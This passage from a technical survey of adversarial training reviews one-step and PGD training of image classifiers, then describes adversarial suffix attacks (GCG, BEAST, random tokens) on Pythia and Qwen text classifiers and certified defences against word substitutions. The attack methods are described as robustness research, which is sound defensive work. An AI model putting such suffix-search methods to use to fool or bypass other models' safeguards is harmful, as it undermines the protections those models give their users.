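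Shortening the perturbation only raises the limit at which training collapses. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to a limit of 6/255. The random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. A much shorter step would avoid the collapse at larger limits, but the network would then train only on perturbations well inside the limit and remain vulnerable to those near it.

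They therefore tried to keep the loss linear directly. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · E over η of [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With GradAlign, plain FGSM training did not collapse at any limit up to 16/255, at 24/255 or 32/255, or when training was extended to 200 epochs. This is stronger evidence than the fall in alignment alone, which could have been a side effect of the collapse. GradAlign makes training about three times as slow as with FGSM alone, because it requires computing how the penalty changes with the weights.

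### N-FGSM: more noise and a longer perturbation

N-FGSM, introduced two years later by de Jorge and colleagues, is evidence against the length explanation. It adds uniform noise of up to twice the limit ε, then takes a gradient step of size ε from the noisy image. It does not clip the result, so a pixel can move by up to 3ε. If the noise and the gradient signs are unrelated, the typical length of the perturbation is √(4/3 + 1) · ε√d, or about 1.53ε√d. That is about 1.5 times the length for plain FGSM, which collapses, and 1.7 times the length for the random start of Wong and colleagues. Under the length explanation, N-FGSM should fail first, but it avoided the collapse at every limit tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, though a few of the largest limits needed different settings. It also matched or beat GradAlign in a third of the time.

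De Jorge and colleagues varied the noise and the gradient step separately. Without noise, lengthening the step never prevented the collapse. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% accuracy under PGD at a limit of 8/255, but a step of 1.5ε gave 0%. A longer gradient step thus needs more noise. Clipping the perturbation back to the limit lowered robustness considerably, because it removed part of the gradient step and left the perturbation closer to pure noise.

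The evidence suggests that one-step training works as long as the loss stays close to linear around each image, so that the gradient at the start of the step still predicts the loss at its end. A shorter step makes this easier because the loss has to be linear over a smaller distance. GradAlign makes the loss more linear with an explicit penalty. Strong noise seems to do so indirectly, since the network has to give the right answer, and the attack takes its gradient, at widely scattered points around each image. In plots by de Jorge and colleagues, the loss surface looked smooth after N-FGSM training, much as it did after GradAlign, but distorted after FGSM training, with or without a random start. The evidence that noise makes the loss more linear comes mostly from such plots, so this link is less certain than the one between linearity and robustness.

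The *SORA* experiments add to this evidence. Teymourian and colleagues adjust the step according to how linear the loss currently is. They compare the gradient before the step, g, with the gradient after it, g′. Both already exist in one-step training, so the comparison takes almost no extra time. With p for the sign of g, they keep a running average v of p·g′/‖g‖₁, which is 1 if the gradient has not changed, and set the longest permitted step to

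α* = 0.02/(1 − v), but at most 2ε

Every pixel then moves by a random amount between zero and α*. With a limit of 8/255, α* is at its maximum of 16/255 when v is 0.9, about 10/255 when v is 0.5, and about 5/255 when v is 0.

The method used the maximum step almost throughout on CIFAR-10, but adjusted it constantly on PathMNIST, a dataset of medical images with fine textures. When Teymourian and colleagues removed one component at a time on PathMNIST, accuracy under PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23% without the adjustment to the linearity of the loss, but only to 45.35% without the random step size for each pixel. They attribute the collapse partly to a lack of variety in the perturbations, but in this test the adjustment to linearity mattered far more.

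Results on PathMNIST also show that strong noise can't always keep the loss linear enough. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM scored 1.90%, compared with 35.54% for *SORA*. Teymourian and colleagues used the same N-FGSM settings for every dataset, which might have put N-FGSM at a disadvantage. But they also searched for better settings for the earlier methods and found none that worked well on PathMNIST without doing significantly worse elsewhere, for example on CIFAR-10.

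### How the collapse unfolds

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a collapse. Pan trained networks on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches, about four times per epoch. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero.

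More frequent measurements showed that the cosine began to fall 200 to 300 batches before robustness did. That is less than one epoch, so checking once per epoch will usually miss this early sign. A weak test can also miss the collapse itself. As accuracy under 10-step PGD disappeared, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%.

Pan then asked why training doesn't undo the damage. The training program also kept a running average of past weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan measured the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robustness to PGD fell by about three-quarters. Because the training loss is almost the same at both ends, gradient descent hardly pushes the weights back toward the robust ones.

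Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapsed network to one with a backdoor, which an attacker has trained to respond to a hidden pattern called a trigger. They argue that after the collapse, one-step perturbations contain a faint trigger for the correct class, which the network processes separately from the image. This would be similar to label leaking. This explanation fits less well with their finding that perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart before the collapse but overlapped completely afterwards, so any class trigger must be a small part of the perturbation. They also found that further training on unaltered images repaired a collapsed network only temporarily.

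According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), a collapsing network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. The paper calls this forgetting an underlying mechanism of the collapse, but its evidence only compares the network before and after, which can't show whether the forgetting causes the collapse or results from it.

### One-step training in 2026

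Pan based a safeguard on the observation about averaged weights. After every epoch, the trainer measures accuracy under 10-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best value, the trainer replaces the current weights with the running average. This safeguard is not enough for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts as well. Pan therefore combined the safeguard with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

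The figures below are accuracies under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. For each method, they come from the weights that did best against PGD on held-out images, so even methods that later collapsed during training show some robustness. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
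| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

On these datasets, the best one-step training now matches PGD training and takes about half the time. Weight averaging matters for a fair comparison, since PGD training without it scored only 44.33% on CIFAR-10.

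The evidence for the safeguard is weaker than the table suggests. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without it and none of four collapsed with it, but it triggered in only one of those runs. Pan calculates that the true collapse rate with the safeguard could still be as high as 53%. In the run where it triggered, the network finished at 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack with a threshold of 8 points, but at only 7.94% with a threshold of 10, because the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already absorbed some of the damage.

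The safeguard also depends on a stronger attack than the one used for training. In 2020, Wong and colleagues similarly checked a single batch with 5-step PGD after each epoch to decide when to stop. Running PGD on a few images takes little time compared with training on it, and can reveal a collapse that doesn't show in the training loss. But the check can miss failures, as in one of Pan's runs without the safeguard, where accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test images collapsed.

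## Training against PGD: what carries over to stronger and different attacks

PGD training usually protects a network better than training on noise or one-step attacks, but PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. An attacker may search the same perturbation set more thoroughly, use perturbations larger than those in training, or change the image in another way, such as rotating it. A PGD-trained network keeps most of its robustness against a more thorough search but often loses much of it against larger perturbations or other kinds of changes.

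### How close PGD comes to the worst perturbation

The loss can have many peaks within the perturbation set, and each run of PGD climbs only one of them. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points, until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This was true for both ordinary and PGD-trained networks.

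The runs reached different local maxima of the loss. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the set, and the loss dipped on the straight line between any two of them. Each image therefore had many perturbations that were about equally damaging, and almost any run of PGD found one.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all of them. They acknowledged that the loss might have a much higher, isolated peak that PGD had missed. If only one starting point in a million led to it, 100,000 runs would have about a 10% chance of finding it. They compared their position to cryptography, which protects only against attackers with realistic computing power.

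The trainer also has to work out how to change the weights. By Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, the trainer can find the worst perturbation δ*, hold it fixed and compute the gradient as if the altered image were an ordinary training image:

gradient over θ of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = gradient over θ of L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither assumption holds for real networks. The loss on PGD examples still fell steadily during training. But approximating the maximum with a weak attack can fail badly, as the collapse of one-step training showed.

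### A more thorough search within the same limit

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on PGD with seven steps of size 2/255 and a perturbation limit of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 50.0% under the attack used in training. With 20 steps instead of seven, accuracy fell to 45.8%. Accuracy was 64.2% when the attacker could only compute perturbations on a separately trained copy of the network.

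Croce and Hein later used AutoAttack, a stronger attack, to lower the CIFAR-10 figure to 44.04% and the MNIST figure to 88.50%. The CIFAR-10 network was thus about six points less accurate against AutoAttack than against the attack it had trained on. Networks that collapse during one-step training lose nearly all their accuracy in the same test.

AutoAttack corrects two weaknesses of ordinary PGD. The first is the fixed step size. AutoAttack starts with steps of 2ε and halves them whenever progress stalls, returning each time to the most damaging point so far. The second is the usual loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when the network is almost certain of the right class. Rounding in the computer can then turn it into exactly zero. Croce and Hein propose a loss based on the scores z that the network gives the classes before it converts them to probabilities:

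loss = −(z_y − highest score of any other class) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying all the scores by a constant makes a network more confident but leaves this ratio unchanged, so overconfidence no longer shrinks the gradient. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy was 79.67% under AutoAttack's version of PGD with the usual loss, and 41.16% when the attack used the new loss and targeted nine wrong classes in turn.

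AutoAttack also includes an attack that uses no gradients, and this was its most effective component against the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. That attack alone reduced accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for the improved versions of PGD. Testing a network only with gradient attacks may therefore slightly overstate its robustness.

Many other defences did far worse. Under AutoAttack, 13 of 49 networks scored more than 10 points below their published accuracy, and eight of those scored more than 30 points below. The most robust networks all used some variation of adversarial training.

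One of the MNIST networks was trained so that its robustness could be proved. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32% against any attack within the perturbation limit, so a stronger attack could lower accuracy by at most another 0.64 points.

Robustness to PGD carries over to stronger attacks within the same perturbation set because the min-max objective is to minimize the maximum loss over the whole set. If PGD already comes close to that maximum, training that lowers PGD's loss also lowers the loss any other attack within the set can reach.

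### The best results by 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. In July 2026, the best robust accuracy it listed was 75.28% on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255 (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). The newest entries date from 2024. Ye and colleagues' network with test-time noise scored slightly higher on CIFAR-10, but its figure is less certain.

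Both leading entries use *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training by adding a step before every activation function. When a feature's value is close to its average over the training images, this step replaces it with the average, which blocks small variations. The gradient is zero in this range, so it makes sense to test such networks with gradient-free attacks too, as AutoAttack does.

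More computing power alone will probably not close the remaining gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10 and fitted formulas to the results. Their best network, trained on 300 million synthetic images, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% as computing power grows.

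In a small study, people also scored about 90% on images that AutoAttack had altered to fool this network. The perturbation had changed roughly one image in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted, so some of the "errors" the benchmark counts are reasonable answers. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre processors.

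### Perturbations larger than those in training

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network with PGD at several limits and tested each version at all of them, using 20 steps of PGD:

| Training limit | Unaltered images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.09% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
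| 1/255 | 93.09% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

The table shows considerable transfer, although Hou and Liu stress how poorly each network does outside its own limit. Training at 1/255 gave 20.50% accuracy against perturbations eight times as large. Robey and colleagues got about 1% by training on uniform noise at the attacker's full limit. The networks differ, but the gap suggests that the direction of the training perturbations matters more than their size. AutoAttack would probably lower all the robust accuracies somewhat.

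On MNIST, robustness ends much more abruptly. Mądry and colleagues found that their network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack passed the training limit of 0.3. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, looked inside a network of the same design and confirmed that it uses thresholds to erase small shifts. Its first layer had learned filters of the form

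output = max(0, α · (pixel − ε))

with ε equal to the training limit. No permitted attack can lift a black pixel over the threshold, but a slightly larger attack can lift all of them at once. No classifier can resist an attacker who may move every pixel by 0.5 or more, because that is enough to turn any image uniformly grey.

To cover many limits with one network, Hou and Liu supply ε as an extra input, which rescales and shifts the network's internal features. This network scored 93.85% on unaltered images, better than the separate network trained at 1/255, and 45.16% at 8/255, better than the one trained at 8/255. The defender has to choose ε when using the network, but rarely knows the attacker's limit. Hou and Liu report that the network remains robust when the chosen value is wrong.

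### Other norms

For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh let an l1 attack change pixel values by a total of about 7.8, enough to move seven values from 0 to 1. Their PGD training included no changes this large, because its l-infinity limit of 4/255 kept each value within 0.016 of the original. The trained network had 71.0% accuracy under l-infinity attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between an l-infinity and an l1 attack for each image.

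The threshold filters caused a failure on MNIST that was harder to detect. Mądry and colleagues had also tested their network with l2 perturbations, and reported quite good accuracy for perturbations up to a length of 4.5. But they used PGD, which follows the gradient, and a threshold filter has zero gradient for any pixel below the threshold. An l2 attacker can push a few pixels over the threshold, but the gradient doesn't indicate that this would help. When Tramèr and Boneh added attacks that use no gradients, accuracy was only 11.3% at a length of 2.

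Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on l1 and l2 attacks, which appeared to make them genuinely robust to those attacks. The l-infinity-trained network had a lower loss than these networks on the same gradient-based attacks, but only because it masked its gradients. As in one-step training, a network can reach a low training loss by making the attack ineffective. Even on the same network, PGD can be a strong attack for one perturbation set and a weak one for another.

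Some conflicts between norms may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for an invented task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One input feature equals the label most of the time, while thousands of others are very noisy and each only very slightly correlated with the label. A classifier can use either kind of feature.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak inputs, each with an average of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. For the class +1, their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. An l-infinity attack of 0.04 on each input lowers the average sum to −200, so its sign is now usually wrong, but changes the strong input by only 0.04. An l1 attack with a total of 2 can flip the strong input from +1 to −1, but can change the sum of the weak inputs by at most 2.

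Now suppose an attacker uses the l-infinity attack on class +1 examples and the l1 attack on class −1 examples. In both cases, the strong input then points to +1 and the weak inputs to −1. The altered examples from the two classes look exactly alike, so no classifier can average better than 50% accuracy against the two attacks. Real images are far more complicated, and Tramèr and Boneh caution that such results don't prove the conflict is inevitable in practice.

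### Rotations, snow and fog

Small rotations and shifts change many pixels by large amounts, so they also fall outside the perturbations used in training. Tramèr and Boneh allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. When an attacker could choose between these and l-infinity attacks, the PGD-trained networks' accuracy fell to 8.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on MNIST.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built attacks that imitate fog, snow and other changes, and search for the most damaging version. They tested networks trained on 100 of the ImageNet classes. To compare very different attacks, they divided each network's accuracy by the best accuracy that training on that same attack could achieve:

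score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six attack sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies at those sizes)

A score of 100 means the network did as well against an attack as networks trained on that attack. The last column shows the average score for six attacks that the networks were not trained on: l1 changes, warping, JPEG-style distortion, fog, snow and a striped noise pattern.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | l-infinity score | Average for six unfamiliar attacks |
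|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, limit 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, limit 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity, limit 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l2, limit 2400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

PGD training carries over to some extent, since it tripled the average score for unfamiliar attacks. Raising the l-infinity limit from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the l-infinity score but lowered the average for the other attacks, a drop that tests using only l-infinity attacks would have missed. Training on l2 attacks carried over best and helped against every attack except fog. These scores may overstate the robustness of all the networks, because each attack had to produce a specific, randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than producing any error.

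Training on random changes also helped a little. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits and does not use the network's gradients, raised a standard ImageNet network's average score from 13.2 to 23.2. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 94.2% to 95.1%, but the network still scored only 6.1 on l-infinity attacks.

A recent experiment suggests that robustness carries over more easily from norm-limited attacks to other kinds of attack than the reverse. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained copies of an l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network for three more epochs, each on a different attack. Training on norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most of the other kinds, such as blur, snow and warping, but training on most of these other kinds lowered robustness to norm-limited attacks. Over all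 pairs of attacks, the losses slightly outweighed the gains.

### Training on several attacks at once

One remedy is to train on every expected attack. Tramèr and Boneh computed several attacks on each image and trained on the most damaging one. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy against an attacker who could choose between l-infinity and l1 perturbations from 16.4% to 61.1%. A single network that resisted each attack as well as a model trained only on that attack could reach 66.2%.

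On MNIST, training with the same method against attacks in three norms gave only about 50% accuracy, because the networks again learned thresholds and masked the gradients for l1 and l2. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both l-infinity attacks and rotations had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine a weaker version of each.

Later gains have been modest. Kang and colleagues found that joint training on l-infinity and l2 attacks took twice as much computation as l2 training but raised the average score for unfamiliar attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. On ImageNet, *Generalist++* (2025) reports an improvement of 0.95 points against an attacker who can use either norm.

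Computing every attack for every batch takes a lot of computation when there are many attacks, so Wang and colleagues, who consider 21, train on one at a time. Their program is more likely to pick an attack if training on it has recently lowered the loss on that attack and the others, but it still tries attacks it has rarely picked. They report better overall robustness than with random selection. The method still protects mainly against attacks that the developer thought to include.

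### What PGD training costs

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a 10-step attack makes each training update take about nine times as much computation. Their 74% network took more than 10²¹ operations to train, for a task with ten classes and tiny images. PGD training also needs larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on PGD examples, the networks gave every image the same label, although networks of the same size learned the task easily from unaltered images.

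Accuracy on unaltered images falls as well. In Hou and Liu's experiments, PGD training at 8/255 lowered it from 95.09% to 84.07%. Bunzel compared the networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones of the same design and found an average loss of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. Differences in training data and methods may account for some of these losses. The leading CIFAR-10 entry has 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

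The losses can be much larger in poor viewing conditions. The PGD-trained network that Ford and colleagues tested did badly under severe contrast changes, and in tests by Kang and colleagues, fog was the only attack that l2 training did not help against. Fog also lowers contrast, so the two failures may have a common cause. PGD training at 8/255 teaches a network to ignore shifts of up to 8 brightness levels. If fog reduces an edge of 80 levels to 8, the network may ignore the edge too.

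## Random tokens and random word swaps: the same test on text classifiers

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran the closest language-model counterpart to the image-noise experiments. They trained some models on random strings of tokens and others on strings from GCG, then attacked both with GCG. Most of the models were text classifiers, whose answers are clearly right or wrong. Training on random strings gave small models some protection and larger models less.

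### Models and attacks

Howe and colleagues used ten sizes of the language model Pythia and several sizes of Qwen2.5, a more capable family. They replaced each model's output layer with one that chooses between two classes, which left the Pythia models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They then trained each model on 20,000 examples of a task, such as recognising spam emails or deciding whether an IMDB film review is positive. Even the smallest model classified 98% of unaltered emails correctly.

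The attacks add a short string to the end of the text. Their success rate counts only texts that the model classified correctly beforehand.

The random-token attack appends ten tokens drawn uniformly from the model's vocabulary and checks the model's answer. If the answer is still right, the attack draws ten new tokens, repeating until the model makes a mistake or the budget runs out. Unlike pixel noise, this attack checks the model's answers, but it doesn't use them to choose the next tokens.

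GCG, the gradient-guided search for token swaps, also used ten tokens here and tried 128 swaps in each iteration. Howe and colleagues optimised a separate string for every text, which makes the attack stronger than one that uses a single string for many texts.

The third attack, BEAST, builds a string of 25 tokens from left to right without gradients. It keeps seven partial strings at a time and, for each, tries seven next tokens proposed by a small language model. Of the resulting 49 strings, it keeps the seven that do the most damage.

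### Training on a growing pool of attacks

Training proceeded in rounds:

1. Attack 200 training texts, using the current model, and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw up to 800 attacked texts from the pool, favouring recent ones and those with a high loss.
3. Add unaltered texts to make 1,000, and train on them.

The attacks got stronger over the rounds, with GCG going from 8 to 64 iterations per text and the random-token attack from 1,024 to 2,048 tries. The smallest models had up to 60 rounds of GCG training or 250 rounds of random-token training, so they trained on at most 50,000 random strings. The largest had only five rounds, because each round takes more computation on a larger model.

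On several tasks, only five rounds of GCG training lowered the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Models trained against 64 iterations of GCG stayed robust against 128.

Howe and colleagues tested random-token training on spam and film-review classification, using Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. After the training, the GCG attack's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models improved less.

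*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalysed the spam data with a stricter test. To pass, a model had to reach a point in training where GCG with 128 iterations succeeded at most 10% of the time, without losing much accuracy on unaltered emails. Models trained on GCG passed, but no model trained on random tokens did, whatever its size.

A drop of more than 20 points is still much better than what pixel noise achieved against PGD. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models use simple rules to recognise attacks, so training on many texts with strange endings is enough to help them. They suggest that larger models need more sophisticated attacks to improve further. They did not test this conjecture.

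Other differences between the models could explain part of the result. Larger models were sometimes harder to fool to begin with, so training could improve them less. On film reviews, before any adversarial training, 10 iterations of GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time but the largest less than 20% of the time. Under the schedule, a model with one billion parameters also trained for only eight rounds, on 1,600 random strings, while the smallest trained on 50,000.

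### Why random strings are weak attacks

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible strings of ten tokens. Over 250 rounds, the random-token attack tries at most about 77 million of them, which is less than one in 10³⁹.

GCG covers even less of the space for any one text, trying about 16,000 strings in 128 iterations. Its advantage is that each try builds on the best string so far.

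Suppose a classifier gives each token in a ten-token string a score and makes a mistake if the total is high enough. Across a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score is about 4.2, so the worst string repeats that token ten times and totals about 42. In a random string, positive and negative scores partly cancel, as they do with pixel noise, and the total is typically about 3.2 above or below zero.

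Taking the best of 1,500 random strings raises the total to about 10. A string with a total of 21, half the maximum, occurs about once in 100 billion draws. An attacker who tests every token at one position, keeps the best and moves on to the next position would find the worst string in 500,000 tries. For this simple classifier, a single gradient gives all the scores.

Training on random strings would make this classifier robust to totals of about 10. Random search would then rarely find a mistake to correct, although totals of up to 42 would still be possible. In a real language model, the effect of one token depends on the others, so the gradient only roughly predicts what a swap will do, and GCG has to test its candidates.

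The advantage of choosing well should therefore grow with the number of options. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, compared random and gradient-chosen typos in machine translation inputs. They measured the damage with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a human one, so a lower score means a stronger attack. When the attacker replaced one character in every word of a French text, gradient-chosen typos lowered the score to 4.27 and random ones to 6.98.

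When the attacker could only swap neighbouring characters, it had fewer options, and the scores were 4.87 and 5.20. In German, random swaps did slightly more damage than chosen ones. But more options didn't always mean a larger gap between random and chosen edits. Inserting a character also offers many options, yet the gap in French was only 0.11.

### Weaker attacks and other positions in the text

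At every model size, training against GCG, the strong attack, also protected against BEAST, a weak one, roughly in proportion to the protection it gave against GCG. Howe and colleagues ran BEAST at lower settings than its developers had used, so this test is only weak evidence of protection against BEAST at full strength.

Howe and colleagues also ran a harder test, inserting GCG strings 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end. Larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly during training or stopped improving. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, handled the new position when classifying spam but not on the harder task of choosing the more harmless of two chatbot conversations.

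When the string came at the front, no model size reliably stayed robust. Howe and colleagues ran this test only once per model because it takes much more computing. The models may have failed because they had partly learned to ignore odd text near the end. Like the image classifiers tested on rotations or fog after PGD training, these models faced changes that their training had not included.

### Attack and defence with more computing power

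Howe and colleagues also estimated how much computing an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of GCG training. For each model size, the relation was roughly

attack computing needed ∝ (training computing)^s, with s below 1

If s were 0.5, doubling the training would raise the computing an attacker needs by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their computing would succeed more often than before. The exponent was even less favourable to the defender when the attacker moved the string to a new position.

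Adversarial training is still worthwhile. In Howe and colleagues' spam experiments, an attack using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded 50% of the time before adversarial training and less than 10% afterwards. The training used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, about as much as attacking ten texts.

Larger models also took more computing power to attack, given the same relative amount of training. Howe and colleagues argue that defenders could eventually have the advantage if that trend continues. But at every model size they tested, attackers gained more than defenders from doubling their computing power.

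Size alone did not reliably protect a model. Without adversarial training, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool on spam than one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by the computing an attack needs, also found that larger models are not consistently more robust and that attackers predictably do better with more computing.

### Random word swaps and worst-case bounds

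Earlier experiments tested random training against a different kind of attack, which replaces words with similar ones. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed up to eight substitutes for each word and let the attacker change every word at once. The choices multiply across words, so the median IMDB review had 10³¹ permitted versions.

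Jia and colleagues trained some networks on random changes by adding four randomly altered copies of every text to the training data. They ruled out ordinary adversarial training as too slow, so they trained other networks to minimize an upper bound on the worst possible loss, which they calculated using interval bound propagation.

A network represents each word as a list of numbers. The method finds the lowest and highest value that each number can take over all permitted substitutes, then works out the possible range of every later value in the network. Suppose one input can lie between 0.1 and 0.3, another between −0.2 and 0.4, and a unit computes twice the first minus the second. Its output must then lie between 2 × 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.2 and 2 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. Repeating this layer by layer gives a limit on the loss:

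loss on a random version ≤ loss on the worst version ≤ interval bound

Random training lowers only the quantity on the left. Lowering the bound on the right also forces down the worst loss, even for versions that no attack has found. A network can't lower this bound by masking its gradients, as networks did in one-step training.

Jia and colleagues tested the networks with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly changes and combines them. They also calculated the share of texts that each network provably classifies correctly in every permitted version. The table shows a convolutional network on IMDB and a simpler network on SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another:

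| Training | IMDB, under attack | IMDB, proved | SNLI, under attack | SNLI, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| Random word swaps | 35.2% | 0.3% | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| Worst-case bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

Training on random swaps helped considerably, but on IMDB the resulting network was still far less robust than the one trained on bounds. The randomly trained network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%, because the bounds are loose for networks that weren't trained on them. The lower and upper limits are nearly equal for the bound-trained network.

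The gap was much smaller on SNLI, where the attacker could change only one of the two sentences. IMDB reviews can be hundreds of words long and have far more permitted versions. With a second type of network on SNLI, random training scored 70.8% under attack and bound training scored 73.7%.

On IMDB, Jia and colleagues tried up to 64 random copies per review, which raised robustness somewhat but never to a high level, so the gap remained. They found that random training did not prevent errors caused by changing many words at once. Against models trained on bounds, the attack either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed.

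Bound training lowered accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 89% to 81%. It took two to four times as long as ordinary training.

### Checking every typo

In the same month, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues published a similar comparison that also included adversarial training, in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019). They used short film-review sentences and allowed up to three changes, either word swaps or typos that replace a character with its neighbour on the keyboard. With so few changes, they could test every permitted version of each sentence, up to 5,136 for word swaps and 1,436,026 for typos.

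The middle columns give accuracy under HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose typos, and accuracy when every possible typo counts:

| Training | Unaltered sentences | Typos, HotFlip | Typos, every version | Word swaps, every version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 69.8% |
| Random changes | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 71.6% |
| HotFlip changes | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 74.6% |
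| Worst-case bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 76.5% |

Training on random typos improved true robust accuracy by only 3.4 points. Training on HotFlip typos improved it more, but testing that network with HotFlip made it look almost three times as robust as it was. For example, HotFlip failed to change a network's classification of "you've seen them a million times", but the exhaustive search found that misspelling "seen" as "sern" changed the classification from negative to positive.

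For word swaps, all four networks scored within seven points of each other. Most words in a short sentence have few permitted substitutes, so random sampling had fewer swaps to miss. These figures are exact for the permitted changes.

### Later comparisons with BERT

Jia, Huang and their colleagues used small networks. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), interval bounds grow exponentially with a network's depth and become useless for BERT, a much deeper language model. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews.

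A comparison on BERT found more favorable results for training on examples chosen without using the model. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) tested several training methods against four word-substitution attacks. On IMDB, the attacks succeeded 63.8% of the time on average against an ordinary BERT model. Training on word swaps chosen to fool the model lowered this to between 49.2% and 59.5%, depending on the method.

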